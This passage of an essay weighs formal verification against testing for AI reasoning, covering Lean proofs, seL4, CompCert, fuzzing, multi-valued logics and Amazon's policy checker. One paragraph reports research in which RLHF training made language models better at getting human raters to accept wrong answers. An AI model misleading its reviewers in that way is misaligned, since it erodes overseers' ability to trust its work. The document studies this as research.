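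Language models may be reducing the labour much further. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John Cook reports that OpenAI needed 17 hours to check a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow in Lean. He estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, allowing a 40-hour week for each page of a textbook and assuming that a page of research takes twenty times as long. The factor of twenty is a guess, and 17 hours on an unknown number of computers is hard to compare with hours of human work. But even if people could have done it in a hundredth of his estimate, they would have needed 1,328 hours. The argument that formal checking takes too much labour is therefore much weaker than it was, at least for mathematics.

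### Verified programs under test

Developers have also produced verified programs that people use, and *New preprint* (Meyer, 2025) introduces a survey of 32 of them. Results from four projects suggest that careful testing finds fewer faults in verified programs than in others, which would be surprising if a guarantee were worth little in practice. Testing does still find faults at the limits of what the proofs cover.

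**seL4** is an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), the core program that decides which other programs may use a computer's memory and devices. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires, whatever requests other programs make. The proof took 200,000 lines in Isabelle and about 20 person-years, of which roughly 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. The work exposed more than a hundred mistakes in code that its developers had already tested.

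The proof assumed that some components worked correctly, including the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly cannot rule out such a flaw.

Formal verification that takes more than two person-years per thousand lines of C would be far too much work for most programs. It may be reasonable for a small program that everything else on a machine depends on, such as a kernel that checks proofs.

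CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program does what the original does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, including CompCert, and looked for disagreements when they ran the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested. In CompCert they found a few errors in an unverified early stage that prepared the C code for translation. They also found that its formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. But after about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translation in the parts that the proof covered. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding parts.

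Verification looks less successful in distributed systems, where several computers have to agree about shared data even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. These findings are the strongest evidence here for the view that the guarantee is unnecessary, since a customer who receives wrong data doesn't care which part caused it.

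**lean-zip** is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, along with its proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes described using a Claude agent to look for faults in the program, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was supposed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that bombard software with altered or malformed input, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code and two faults elsewhere.

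The first fault was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which no theorems covered. An archive records how much data it contains, and the program tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The computer keeps these numbers in 64 bits, and counts past the largest one start again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then n + 24 becomes 23. The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then write far more than that into the space. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

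Those 105 million runs are weaker evidence about the proofs than they might seem, because the fuzzers checked mainly for crashes and memory misuse, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The fuzzers could have missed a wrong byte in a decompressed file. For such errors, the theorem is much better evidence than the fuzzing.

Testing found faults in CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip that developers would have missed if they had relied on the proofs alone. But nearly all the faults were in code, specifications or tools that had been assumed correct without proof. A user can't assume that a verified program is free of faults, though a developer can decide where to test hardest by checking what the proof doesn't cover.

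### How much testing a small failure rate needs

If a system only has to be reliable enough, someone must show that it is. Suppose it fails on each question independently with probability p. The chance that it answers n questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. So if testers see no failures in n questions, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

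The table shows what this means if an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | nearly 3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 280 years |

For a system that suggests which form to fill in, one failure in a thousand may be acceptable, and 500 hours of marking is a reasonable amount of work. A guarantee is unnecessary in this case, and demanding a proof would waste money. If the system could fail only once in a million times, marking would take more than ten times the labour of the seL4 proof. If a single failure occurred during testing, the testers would need about 4.7 million trials to reach the same confidence.

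Users of a popular system could run three million trials in a few days, but they would bear the risk and would have to notice the failures. People who ask a machine because they can't check the reasoning would struggle to do that. Ana might not learn that the answer was wrong until her employer had filled her job.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble future use. Fuzzing lean-zip produced 105 million runs without a memory error in the verified code, which would put the failure rate below about one in 35 million if the runs were independent and typical of the files that people compress. They are neither, because a fuzzer deliberately chooses strange inputs and often makes new ones by altering old ones.

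Typical inputs can be just as misleading. The fault in Lean's runtime appears only for the 24 largest values of a 64-bit number. Testers picking numbers at random would hit one of those values about once in 770 million billion attempts. An ordinary user would almost never trigger the fault, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore offers little protection when someone may be trying to make the system fail. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including the ones an attacker would choose.

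Defenders of the position can answer that, instead of testing one system three million times, people could build two, test each on 3,000 questions, and accept an answer only if both agree. If each is wrong once in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in a million. But if half of the first system's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the second shares, both will be wrong once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

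### Whether human safeguards work for machines

Two lawyers can make the same mistake, but they have had different teachers, clients and bad experiences. Copies of one language model have had the same training, so asking a second copy is more like asking the same lawyer again. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If there are three wrong answers to choose from, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

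Proof assistants have a similar weakness. Every Lean program relied on the same faulty runtime, and a mistake in a widely used kernel could affect every proof it checks. But a kernel is small and does one job, so people can inspect it or write a second one from scratch, which nobody knows how to do for the habits a language model picks up in training.

Human safeguards also assume that reviewers can check the work they are given. This was a problem even before language models. Asperti and colleagues recount that referees at a leading journal spent three years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which relied on large computer calculations. The referees concluded that the proof was probably right but said they could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began Flyspeck, a project to verify the proof formally by computer.

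Language models have made the problem more common, because they produce plausible work much faster than people can assess it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. In July 2025 he wrote that only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability, and that many of the others looked AI-generated. The reports took almost no effort to produce, but volunteers had to investigate each one. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

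More reviewers would help, and so would asking for evidence that is quick to check. The report that lean-zip crashes included a 156-byte file, which anyone can open to check the claim. A machine-checked proof makes a mathematical claim similarly quick to check, so a referee can spend the time on whether the theorem is interesting and means what the author says. Neither kind of evidence helps much with a medical opinion, where a reviewer may have to repeat most of the work.

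Finally, reviewers can be fooled, and training may make models better at fooling them. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training rewards both. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge answers to reading and programming problems. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 per cent on the reading problems and 18.3 per cent on the programming ones.

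Human experts can be persuasive and wrong too, and courts deal with this by giving the other side a lawyer. A similar arrangement might work for machines if the opponent did not share the first model's mistakes and the judge had enough time. The people in the experiment had no opponent to help them and little time, so reviewers in a hospital or a law firm might do better. A kernel has the advantage that its result does not depend on how convincing an argument sounds, so it will reject the backwards argument about Ana's service however well a model has written it.

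## Which inferences count as correct when information is incomplete or contradictory

A kernel enforces whatever rules its designers give it. Classical logic suits mathematics, where people hope the axioms are consistent and nobody withdraws a theorem because of a new fact. But company records contradict each other, legal rules have exceptions, and doctors have to act on symptoms that fit several diseases. People who reason well about such things draw some conclusions that classical logic does not support and avoid others that it does. Anyone building a mechanism that allows only correct inferences therefore has to choose a standard of correctness first, and people who want such a guarantee may disagree about which standard to use.

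### When sources contradict each other

In classical logic, two conflicting records about a warehouse were enough to prove that Paris is in Peru. The logician Nuel Belnap wanted to stop computers from reasoning like this. Belnap (1977), in *How a Computer Should Think*, considered a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from a database, when several fallible people have supplied the data. The computer cannot tell who is right, but it can keep track of what they have told it. For any statement, there are four possibilities:

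- told true: somebody has reported that it is true, and nobody that it is false
- told false: somebody has reported that it is false, and nobody that it is true
- both: the computer has received both reports
- neither: it has received no report

These values describe the reports, since the warehouse itself is either empty or not. The computer works out the values of longer statements from their parts. It counts "not P" as reported true if P is reported false, and the other way round. It counts "P or Q" as reported true if at least one half is, and as reported false only if both halves are. An inference is valid if its conclusion is reported true, whatever the reports may be, whenever all its premises are. (A statement with the value "both" passes this test, because somebody has reported it true.)

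Suppose a stock-taker reports that the warehouse is empty and the van is in the garage, a driver reports that the warehouse is not empty, and neither mentions Paris.

| Query | Reported true? | Reported false? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the warehouse empty? | yes | yes | both |
| Is the van in the garage? | yes | no | told true |
| Is the warehouse empty or Paris in Peru? | yes | no | told true |
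| Is Paris in Peru? | no | no | neither |

The classical argument derived "Paris is in Peru" from the "or" statement and the report that the warehouse is not empty. Here that step is invalid, because both premises are reported true and the conclusion is not. The contradiction affects the answer about the warehouse but not the answers about the van and Paris.

The drawback is that Belnap's logic also blocks the inference about Elizabeth's Saturn, which depended on the same step, because the reports about her Honda might conflict. Modus ponens has the same problem if "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", as it does in classical logic. The argument about Ana's medical leave would then fail at its first step, unless the designers added a stronger kind of "if".

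A system could allow the inference from "she owns a Honda or a Saturn" and "she doesn't own a Honda" to "she owns a Saturn" whenever it has no conflicting reports about the Honda. In that case, the first statement can be reported true only if somebody has reported that she owns a Saturn. But if a conflicting report about the Honda arrived later, the system would have to withdraw a conclusion it had already given.

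Belnap proposed only that his logic "should sometimes be used", and with consistent data classical logic is more useful because it yields the conclusion about the Saturn. A related point applies to philosophers who think that more than one logic is correct, such as J. C. Beall and Greg Restall, who keep the usual definition of validity but let different logics count different things as "cases". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* argues that if two logics both preserve truth and one allows more inferences, anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the one that allows more. With contradictory data, that reason disappears, because the extra inferences include the one about Paris.

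Even the number of truth values is a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a computer that gets its data from several of Belnap's computers. If one reports "told true" and another reports "both", recording "both" would lose information. The new computer therefore needs a value for every combination of the four reports, which makes sixteen. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) adds a fifth value to Belnap's four for things that cannot be known, and interprets "neither" as "not known yet". That distinction would matter to a user deciding whether to wait for more information.

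### A language model as the source of facts

A language model can also supply contradictory data. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) connected one to a reasoning program of the kind Belnap had in mind. The program handles the logical words. To get the value of a simple statement, it queries the model separately on whether the statement can be verified and whether it can be refuted. In one example, the model could do neither for the statement that America was discovered in 1492. Its answer described the date as right from a European point of view, but incomplete because Indigenous peoples and Norse sailors had arrived earlier. The software can repeat each query several times and take the majority answer. It then stores the answer permanently, so a statement's value cannot change in the middle of an argument.

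Allen and colleagues prove that this arrangement keeps the underlying logic sound and complete. The proof is short because the logic's soundness already covers every possible assignment of values to simple statements, and the language model only selects one of them. For the same reason, the theorem would still hold if stored coin tosses replaced the model. The theorem guarantees that the program's conclusions follow from the model's verdicts, but not that the verdicts are true, and the permanent storage it requires preserves any wrong ones.

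A recorded session shows how the program handles a conflict. The user enters "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is a human", and the program infers that Socrates is mortal. The user then enters "Socrates is a pig". The language model, GPT-4o, refutes this statement, so the program records evidence for and against it and reports one conflict. The program does not derive arbitrary statements from the conflict, but it leaves the false statement in place, so someone still has to decide whether the statement is true.

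Allen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half the answers were right. The researchers compared asking their two questions with the usual method of asking once whether an answer is true or false. The table gives averages for three leading models of the time: Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score, macro F1, combines performance on right and wrong answers. A perfect judge would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

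| Test | One question: score | One question: share judged | Two questions: score | Two questions: share judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.63 | 100% | 0.70 | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 0.66 | 100% | 0.74 | 58% |

The models abstained on about 40 per cent of the items and still made many mistakes on the rest. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest items. A fairer comparison would let the one-question method skip its least certain 40 per cent as well.

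These models abstained on about 30 per cent of items because they both verified and refuted the same answer, and on about 11 per cent because they could do neither. Newer models may contradict themselves less. But if a designer had put those verdicts into a classical prover as premises, the first contradiction would have let it prove anything. A system that takes its facts from a language model therefore seems to need a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, although such a logic does not make the facts more accurate.

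### Rules with exceptions

In classical logic, a new premise never invalidates an old conclusion. Legal reasoning often works differently. Suppose Ana's company has these two rules:

1. The company keeps an eligible employee's job open.
2. The company does not keep the job open if the employee's contract ends during the leave. This rule overrides rule 1.

In default reasoning, the system applies a general rule unless it has information that an exception applies. Given only that Ana is eligible for leave, it concludes that the company must keep her job open. If someone then adds that her contract ends during the leave, the system withdraws that conclusion and draws the opposite one.

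A designer could avoid defaults by writing the exception into the rule: "if an employee is eligible and her contract does not end during the leave, the company keeps her job open." A classical kernel can check inferences from that rule, but it needs the premise that Ana's contract does not end during the leave. If the records don't mention an end date, she gets no answer. The default rule gives her one by assuming that the exception does not apply unless the records show that it does. Choosing between these rules is similar to assigning the burden of proof in law. It may be reasonable to expect the company to produce the contract if it wants to rely on the exception, but that is a decision for the designer that logic alone can't settle.

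Designers also need a policy for rules that conflict without a stated priority. Suppose a third rule protects the jobs of pregnant employees, and a pregnant employee's contract ends during her leave. A cautious system would draw no conclusion about her job, while a less cautious one might present each outcome as defensible. Both systems follow the company's rules, and a checker can enforce either policy once someone has chosen it.

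*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines default rules with language models. A language model first selects the relevant rules from a long document and organizes them, along with the facts of the case. The model then translates this material into a program for ErgoAI, a reasoning engine in which some rules can override others. Software corrects simple errors in the program, discards any parts ErgoAI still can't process, and runs the queries. Finally, a language model reads the remaining program and any query results, and decides whether a claim about the case follows from the rules and facts, contradicts them, or does neither.

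Discarding faulty parts is more dangerous in default reasoning than in classical logic, where losing a premise never lets a system prove anything new. If a default system loses an exception, it applies the general rule where it should not. For example, deleting rule 2 because of a misplaced bracket would leave Ana with a confident but wrong answer. To avoid this, a system should abstain when any rule that might affect the answer fails to load.

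The researchers tested six models on contracts, American tax law, clinical trial reports, and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Newer models already scored 90 to 95 per cent on existing tests of this kind, so the researchers rewrote the claims to include more negations, conditions and exceptions. The table compares the best ordinary prompting method with LOGicalThought for one small model and one large one.

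| Subject | LLaMA 3.1-8B, best prompt | LLaMA 3.1-8B, LOGicalThought | DeepSeek R1, best prompt | DeepSeek R1, LOGicalThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 44.3% | 50.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Tax law | 65.1% | 69.7% | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| Clinical trials | 67.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 73.5% |
| Dungeons & Dragons | 64.4% | 69.8% | 93.3% | 95.3% |

Across all models and subjects, the system beat the best prompting method by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Many of the individual differences are small compared with the margin of error, which is about 3 points either way for tax law. The engine was chosen largely because it can handle exceptions, but its gains on claims with exceptions were modest. The largest was 5.5 points, compared with 13.2 on conditional claims, and on contract claims with exceptions the system did slightly worse than the best prompt.

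The final answer is also not guaranteed to follow from the reasoning. Nananukul and colleagues used a language model to assess the reasoning in cases where their method, LOGicalThought, and step-by-step prompting gave different answers. LOGicalThought's reasoning was rated correct but its answer was wrong in 28 per cent of these cases, compared with 41 per cent for step-by-step prompting. If those assessments are right, taking the answer directly from the reasoning engine might prevent some of these errors, although the engine's program can also be wrong or incomplete.

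### Induction and diagnosis

A default rule tells the system what to conclude when it knows of no exception. A doctor who sees a positive test result has no such rule, because the result is compatible with both health and disease. The most anyone can require is that the doctor's probabilities be consistent with each other and fit the evidence.

Probabilities cohere if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of "she has the disease" and "she does not" must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a system gives the first 70 per cent and the second 50 per cent. A person who bet on these probabilities would pay £70 for a ticket worth £100 if she has the disease, and £50 for one worth £100 if she does not. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the person would be certain to lose £20.

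A program can check both coherence and how a probability changes with evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of a population, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. The probability that a person with a positive result has the disease is therefore 90 out of 981, or about 9 per cent.

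In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same calculation gives about 91 per cent. Both answers are coherent and follow validly from their starting figures. If the system uses the clinic's figure for someone who came in for routine screening, a coherence checker won't detect the error. Someone has to compare the system's probabilities with real patients' outcomes to find out whether the figures fit. About nine in ten of the people given a 90 per cent probability should turn out to have the disease. So in diagnosis, even committed supporters of a guarantee have to rely partly on the system's measured accuracy.

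The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that coherence matters for its own sake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who believes both a statement and its negation could restore coherence by giving up the one the evidence supports. On his view, the fault is that at least one of the beliefs lacked support from the start. A system that adjusted its figures only to make them add up would have the same fault.

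*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) describes a small system whose probabilities can be coherent without being based on evidence. The system gives rules a weight of 0.99 for "always", 0.9 for "usually" and 0.5 for "sometimes". It makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and it passed all 44 of Coppola's tests. But the rule that birds usually fly gets its 0.9 from the word "usually", not from data about birds. When the system cannot derive an answer, it returns 0.5, so a user can't tell "unknown" from evenly balanced evidence. Belnap's values "neither" and "both" would distinguish the two. The method that calculates the probabilities is also not guaranteed to settle on an answer, although Coppola cites studies in which it usually did.

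### What follows and what to believe

Even a valid deduction does not settle what a person should believe. Suppose a clerk enters Ana's start date as 1926 instead of 2026. The system validly derives that she has worked for the company for about a century and is therefore eligible for leave. Anyone who notices the first conclusion should reject it and correct the date, which shows that Ana has worked there for less than a year.

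The philosopher Gilbert Harman used this kind of case to separate logic, which describes which statements follow from which, from the theory of reasoning, which is about which beliefs people should adopt, keep or give up. He wrote that "logical principles are not directly rules of belief revision." If someone believes P and "if P then Q", and discovers that Q is absurd, modus ponens shows that they can't consistently keep both premises and reject Q, but it does not show whether to accept Q or drop a premise.

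Harman had other objections to the idea that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. "Ana works here or pigs can fly" follows from "Ana works here", and so do endless other statements that nobody has reason to think about. Some consequences would take more than a lifetime to derive. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, agrees with Harman that devising a logic and devising a theory of reasoning are separate tasks, so logic needs a further principle before it can guide thought.

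John MacFarlane called such a principle a "bridge principle" and classified the candidates in 2004. Each has the form "if these premises entail this conclusion, then ...", followed by a statement about what a person should believe. The statement can express an obligation, a permission or merely a reason. It can concern believing the conclusion or not disbelieving it. It can also apply to different parts of the sentence, in three ways, so there are eighteen combinations. Two of them show why the wording matters:

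- If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.
- You ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.

Under the first principle, a clerk who believes the start date ought also to believe in the century of service. The second lets the clerk reject the date instead, and it doesn't require anyone to form opinions about flying pigs. It still forbids people to disbelieve consequences they could never have worked out, but one can limit it to consequences they know about.

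The preface paradox is a harder problem. A writer believes each of the 300 claims in her carefully researched book but also believes, from experience with other books, that at least one of them is wrong. Together the claims imply that all of them are true, which she disbelieves. She violates even the second principle, yet she seems reasonable. MacFarlane accepted that she has conflicting obligations and cannot meet them all.

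Hartry Field's alternative uses degrees of belief. If a conclusion follows from some premises, a person's uncertainty about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of their uncertainties about the premises. This is because a valid conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If the author is 99 per cent sure of each of the book's 300 claims, the uncertainties add up to 300 per cent, so the author may doubt that all the claims are true. If the claims were independent, the probability that all of them were true would be about 5 per cent.

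The original argument about Ana's job has only three premises. If she is 98 per cent sure of each, she should be at least 94 per cent sure that the company must keep her job open. The bound would be the same if the proof took a thousand steps, as long as a kernel had checked them. A system could print such a bound beside each proof, but only if somebody supplied reasonable probabilities for the premises.

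### What a mechanism can certify

A guarantee can therefore cover more than classical deduction, as long as its wording fits the kind of reasoning involved.

| Reasoning | What a mechanism can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The conclusion is true if the premises are. | whether the premises are true |
| Reasoning from conflicting records | The conclusion follows from the reports in a logic that contains contradictions. | which reports are right |
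| Rules with exceptions | The rules yield the conclusion from exactly these facts. | whether a missing fact would change it |
| Induction and diagnosis | The probabilities cohere and follow from the stated figures. | whether the figures fit the case |

A program can check each claim in the middle column using fixed rules. A certificate for a default conclusion never becomes false if it lists the facts that the system used. If Ana's contract turns up next week, she will need a new answer, but it will still be true that the rules protected her job on the facts recorded today.

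The danger is that a system will present one kind of certificate as another. A default rule can't justify telling Ana, "The company must keep your job open." A mechanism can certify the qualified version, "According to the records on 7 October, which contain no end date for your contract, the company must keep your job open," and from this Ana can tell which document to look for.

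## Whether the formal statement says what the user meant

A kernel checks that each step of a proof is valid, but it doesn't check that the definitions match what the user meant. Suppose Ana's company requires a year's service for medical leave, and the software that translates the policy into logic defines "service" as having joined in an earlier calendar year. Ana joined in December and asks about leave in January. The kernel accepts the proof that she qualifies. Every step is valid and every premise is true under the software's definition, but the answer is wrong because she has worked there for only a month.

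The fault lies in the formalization, the translation from ordinary language into a formal one. A proof checker cannot detect it, because the checker receives only the formulas, not the words they came from. Someone who thinks the guarantee is unnecessary can therefore argue that it adds little, because if Ana depends on a fallible translator to use the kernel, her answer is only as reliable as the translator. A supporter can reply that the company has to translate its policy only once, and that people can inspect the translation before anyone relies on it. The strength of this reply depends on how often translations are wrong and how many of the errors an inspection would catch.

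### From a written policy to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, Amazon's system for testing a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. All but one of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services, including Cook, who recommended such tools for health care and finance.

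The system first turns the policy into rules. A language model reads the document section by section and writes variables, such as "isLowSeason", and formulas that connect them. Software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, and people can then correct the result. This happens once for each policy.

When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then looks for a case where the rules and premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the verdict is "valid".

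Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with the admission policy of a park:

- Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75 per cent of that.
- Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off.
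- A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense".

A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to come in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash towards admission | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
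| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the visitor is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can get in and keep six cents. "Not enough" therefore doesn't follow from the policy. The solver returns "satisfiable", meaning the conclusion could be true or false given the premises, and the system shows one case of each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer valid. They assumed credits could not help because credits reduce the discount, and neither worked out the price with credits.

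The verdict also depends on the meaning of "final expense". The system applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If the park taxes the $38.125 admission fee instead, the total with 15 credits is $35.94, and she doesn't have enough money. She could still get in for $34.94 by buying 20 credits and using 19, but the policy doesn't specify whether visitors may leave a credit unused. Only the park can decide which of these readings applies, though the solver can do the arithmetic correctly for any of them.

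The system can have three language models translate the question and answer separately to catch mistranslations. It then uses the solver to compare what the translations mean, so "at least $50" and "not less than $50" count as the same. For each inference from premises to a conclusion, it calculates the share of translations that support it. At the strictest setting, all three must support the inference; otherwise, the system reports an ambiguous translation and gives no verdict.

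### What the 99.2 per cent measures

Bayless and colleagues tested the system on 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. The answer was valid in 349 pairs. The researchers made most of the other pairs by altering valid answers, for example by dropping a condition or changing "yes" to "no". Nobody reviewed the rules the system had written. The published results cover 1,566 decisions, three for each pair, so the researchers seem to have run every pair three times.

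| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 163 | 884 |
| Other answers | 13 | 506 |

Bayless and colleagues report that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". They use "soundness" for the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which differs from its meaning in logic. "Approval score" is a less confusing name. With 13 wrong approvals in 1,566 decisions, the score is 99.2 per cent.

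The approval score counts every refusal as a success, even when the refused answer was valid, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. Someone who receives an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, and here 13 of 176 (7.4 per cent) were. The company that runs the chatbot also needs to know what share of valid answers the checker approves, which was 15.6 per cent.

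The next table compares the system with some of the alternatives in the same test. One is a panel of three language models that approves an answer only if all three judge it valid. Another, SelfCheckGPT, looks for inconsistencies between several responses from a language model.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved | Approval score |
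|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations | 163 | 13 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 332 | 22 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| Panel of three language models | 304 | 26 | 7.9% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 746 | 78 | 9.5% | 71.3% | 95.0% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 100% |

Amazon's system made the fewest wrong approvals, largely because it approved so few answers. Its approvals were hardly more trustworthy than those of the panel, which approved nearly twice as many valid answers. Bayless and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong refusal in regulated industries. That is reasonable if people handle the refused answers, but these would include five out of six valid answers.

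The test may also make the system look worse than it would in use. A third of the test answers were invalid, and a good chatbot should do better. Suppose 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers are valid and the system approves valid and invalid answers at the same rates as in the test. Of 10,000 answers, it would approve about 1,480 of the 9,500 valid ones and 12 or 13 of the 500 invalid ones, so fewer than one approval in a hundred would be wrong. This estimate assumes that a chatbot's own mistakes are as easy to catch as those the researchers introduced by altering conditions.

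If the solver worked correctly, each of the 13 wrongly approved conclusions followed from the formulas, so the fault must lie in the rules, the translation of the answer, or the researchers' label for it. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, removed 9 wrong approvals but also 169 right ones. The share of approvals that were wrong rose slightly, though the numbers are small enough for that to be chance. The comparison of more than 350 models suggests that language models often misread a sentence in the same way. All three translations also rely on the same rules, so agreement between them can't reveal a mistake in the rules.

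### What people found in an airline's policy

Bayless and colleagues also measured the effect of people correcting the rules. They had the system formalize Ryanair's refund policy, spent several person-hours revising the rules it produced, and tested both versions on 62 answers, of which 44 were valid.

| | Rules as generated | Rules after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 11 | 20 |
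| Other answers approved | 2 | 0 |
| Valid answers refused | 33 | 24 |
| Other answers refused | 16 | 18 |

Before the revision, the system wrongly approved 2 of the 18 answers that were not valid, or 11.1 per cent. (Bayless and colleagues print 8.7 per cent, which does not match their counts.) Afterwards it approved none of them and nearly twice as many valid answers. In this case, better rules improved both accuracy and coverage, whereas comparing translations had improved one but reduced the other.

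Eighteen cases are too few to show that wrong approvals had become rare. If the system still approved 15 per cent of such answers, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of approving none of the 18. The researchers had also run some of the tests while revising the rules, and held back only about a third. If six of the 18 cases were held back, those six alone would be compatible with a rate of up to 39 per cent by the same standard.

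The mistakes they found are more informative than the percentages. The policy states near the start that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. It gives exceptions later, including one for passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The language model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions and the later passage into a second rule, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both eligible and not eligible. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from such a contradiction. The system checks for contradictions before it tests the conclusion, and its verdict, "impossible", led the reviewers to the two rules. They could then write the exception into the general rule, as a designer can do instead of using a default rule.

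Another problem was in the policy itself, which says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is at least five hours late. The airline had not made clear whether this includes people who took the delayed flight, so no translator could get this right from the text alone. Bayless and colleagues write that only people with authority can give the definitive interpretation. That works for a park's admission fee, but in a dispute about a refund or a job, the company that reviews the rules is also one of the parties, and a tribunal may later read the same sentence differently. A certificate that Ana's answer follows from the company's rules would then be correct, but it would not establish what she is entitled to.

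Reviewing a long policy is also a lot of work. The system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At five minutes per rule, a reviewer would need about three working weeks to read each rule once, without considering how the rules interact.

### A proof about fluids

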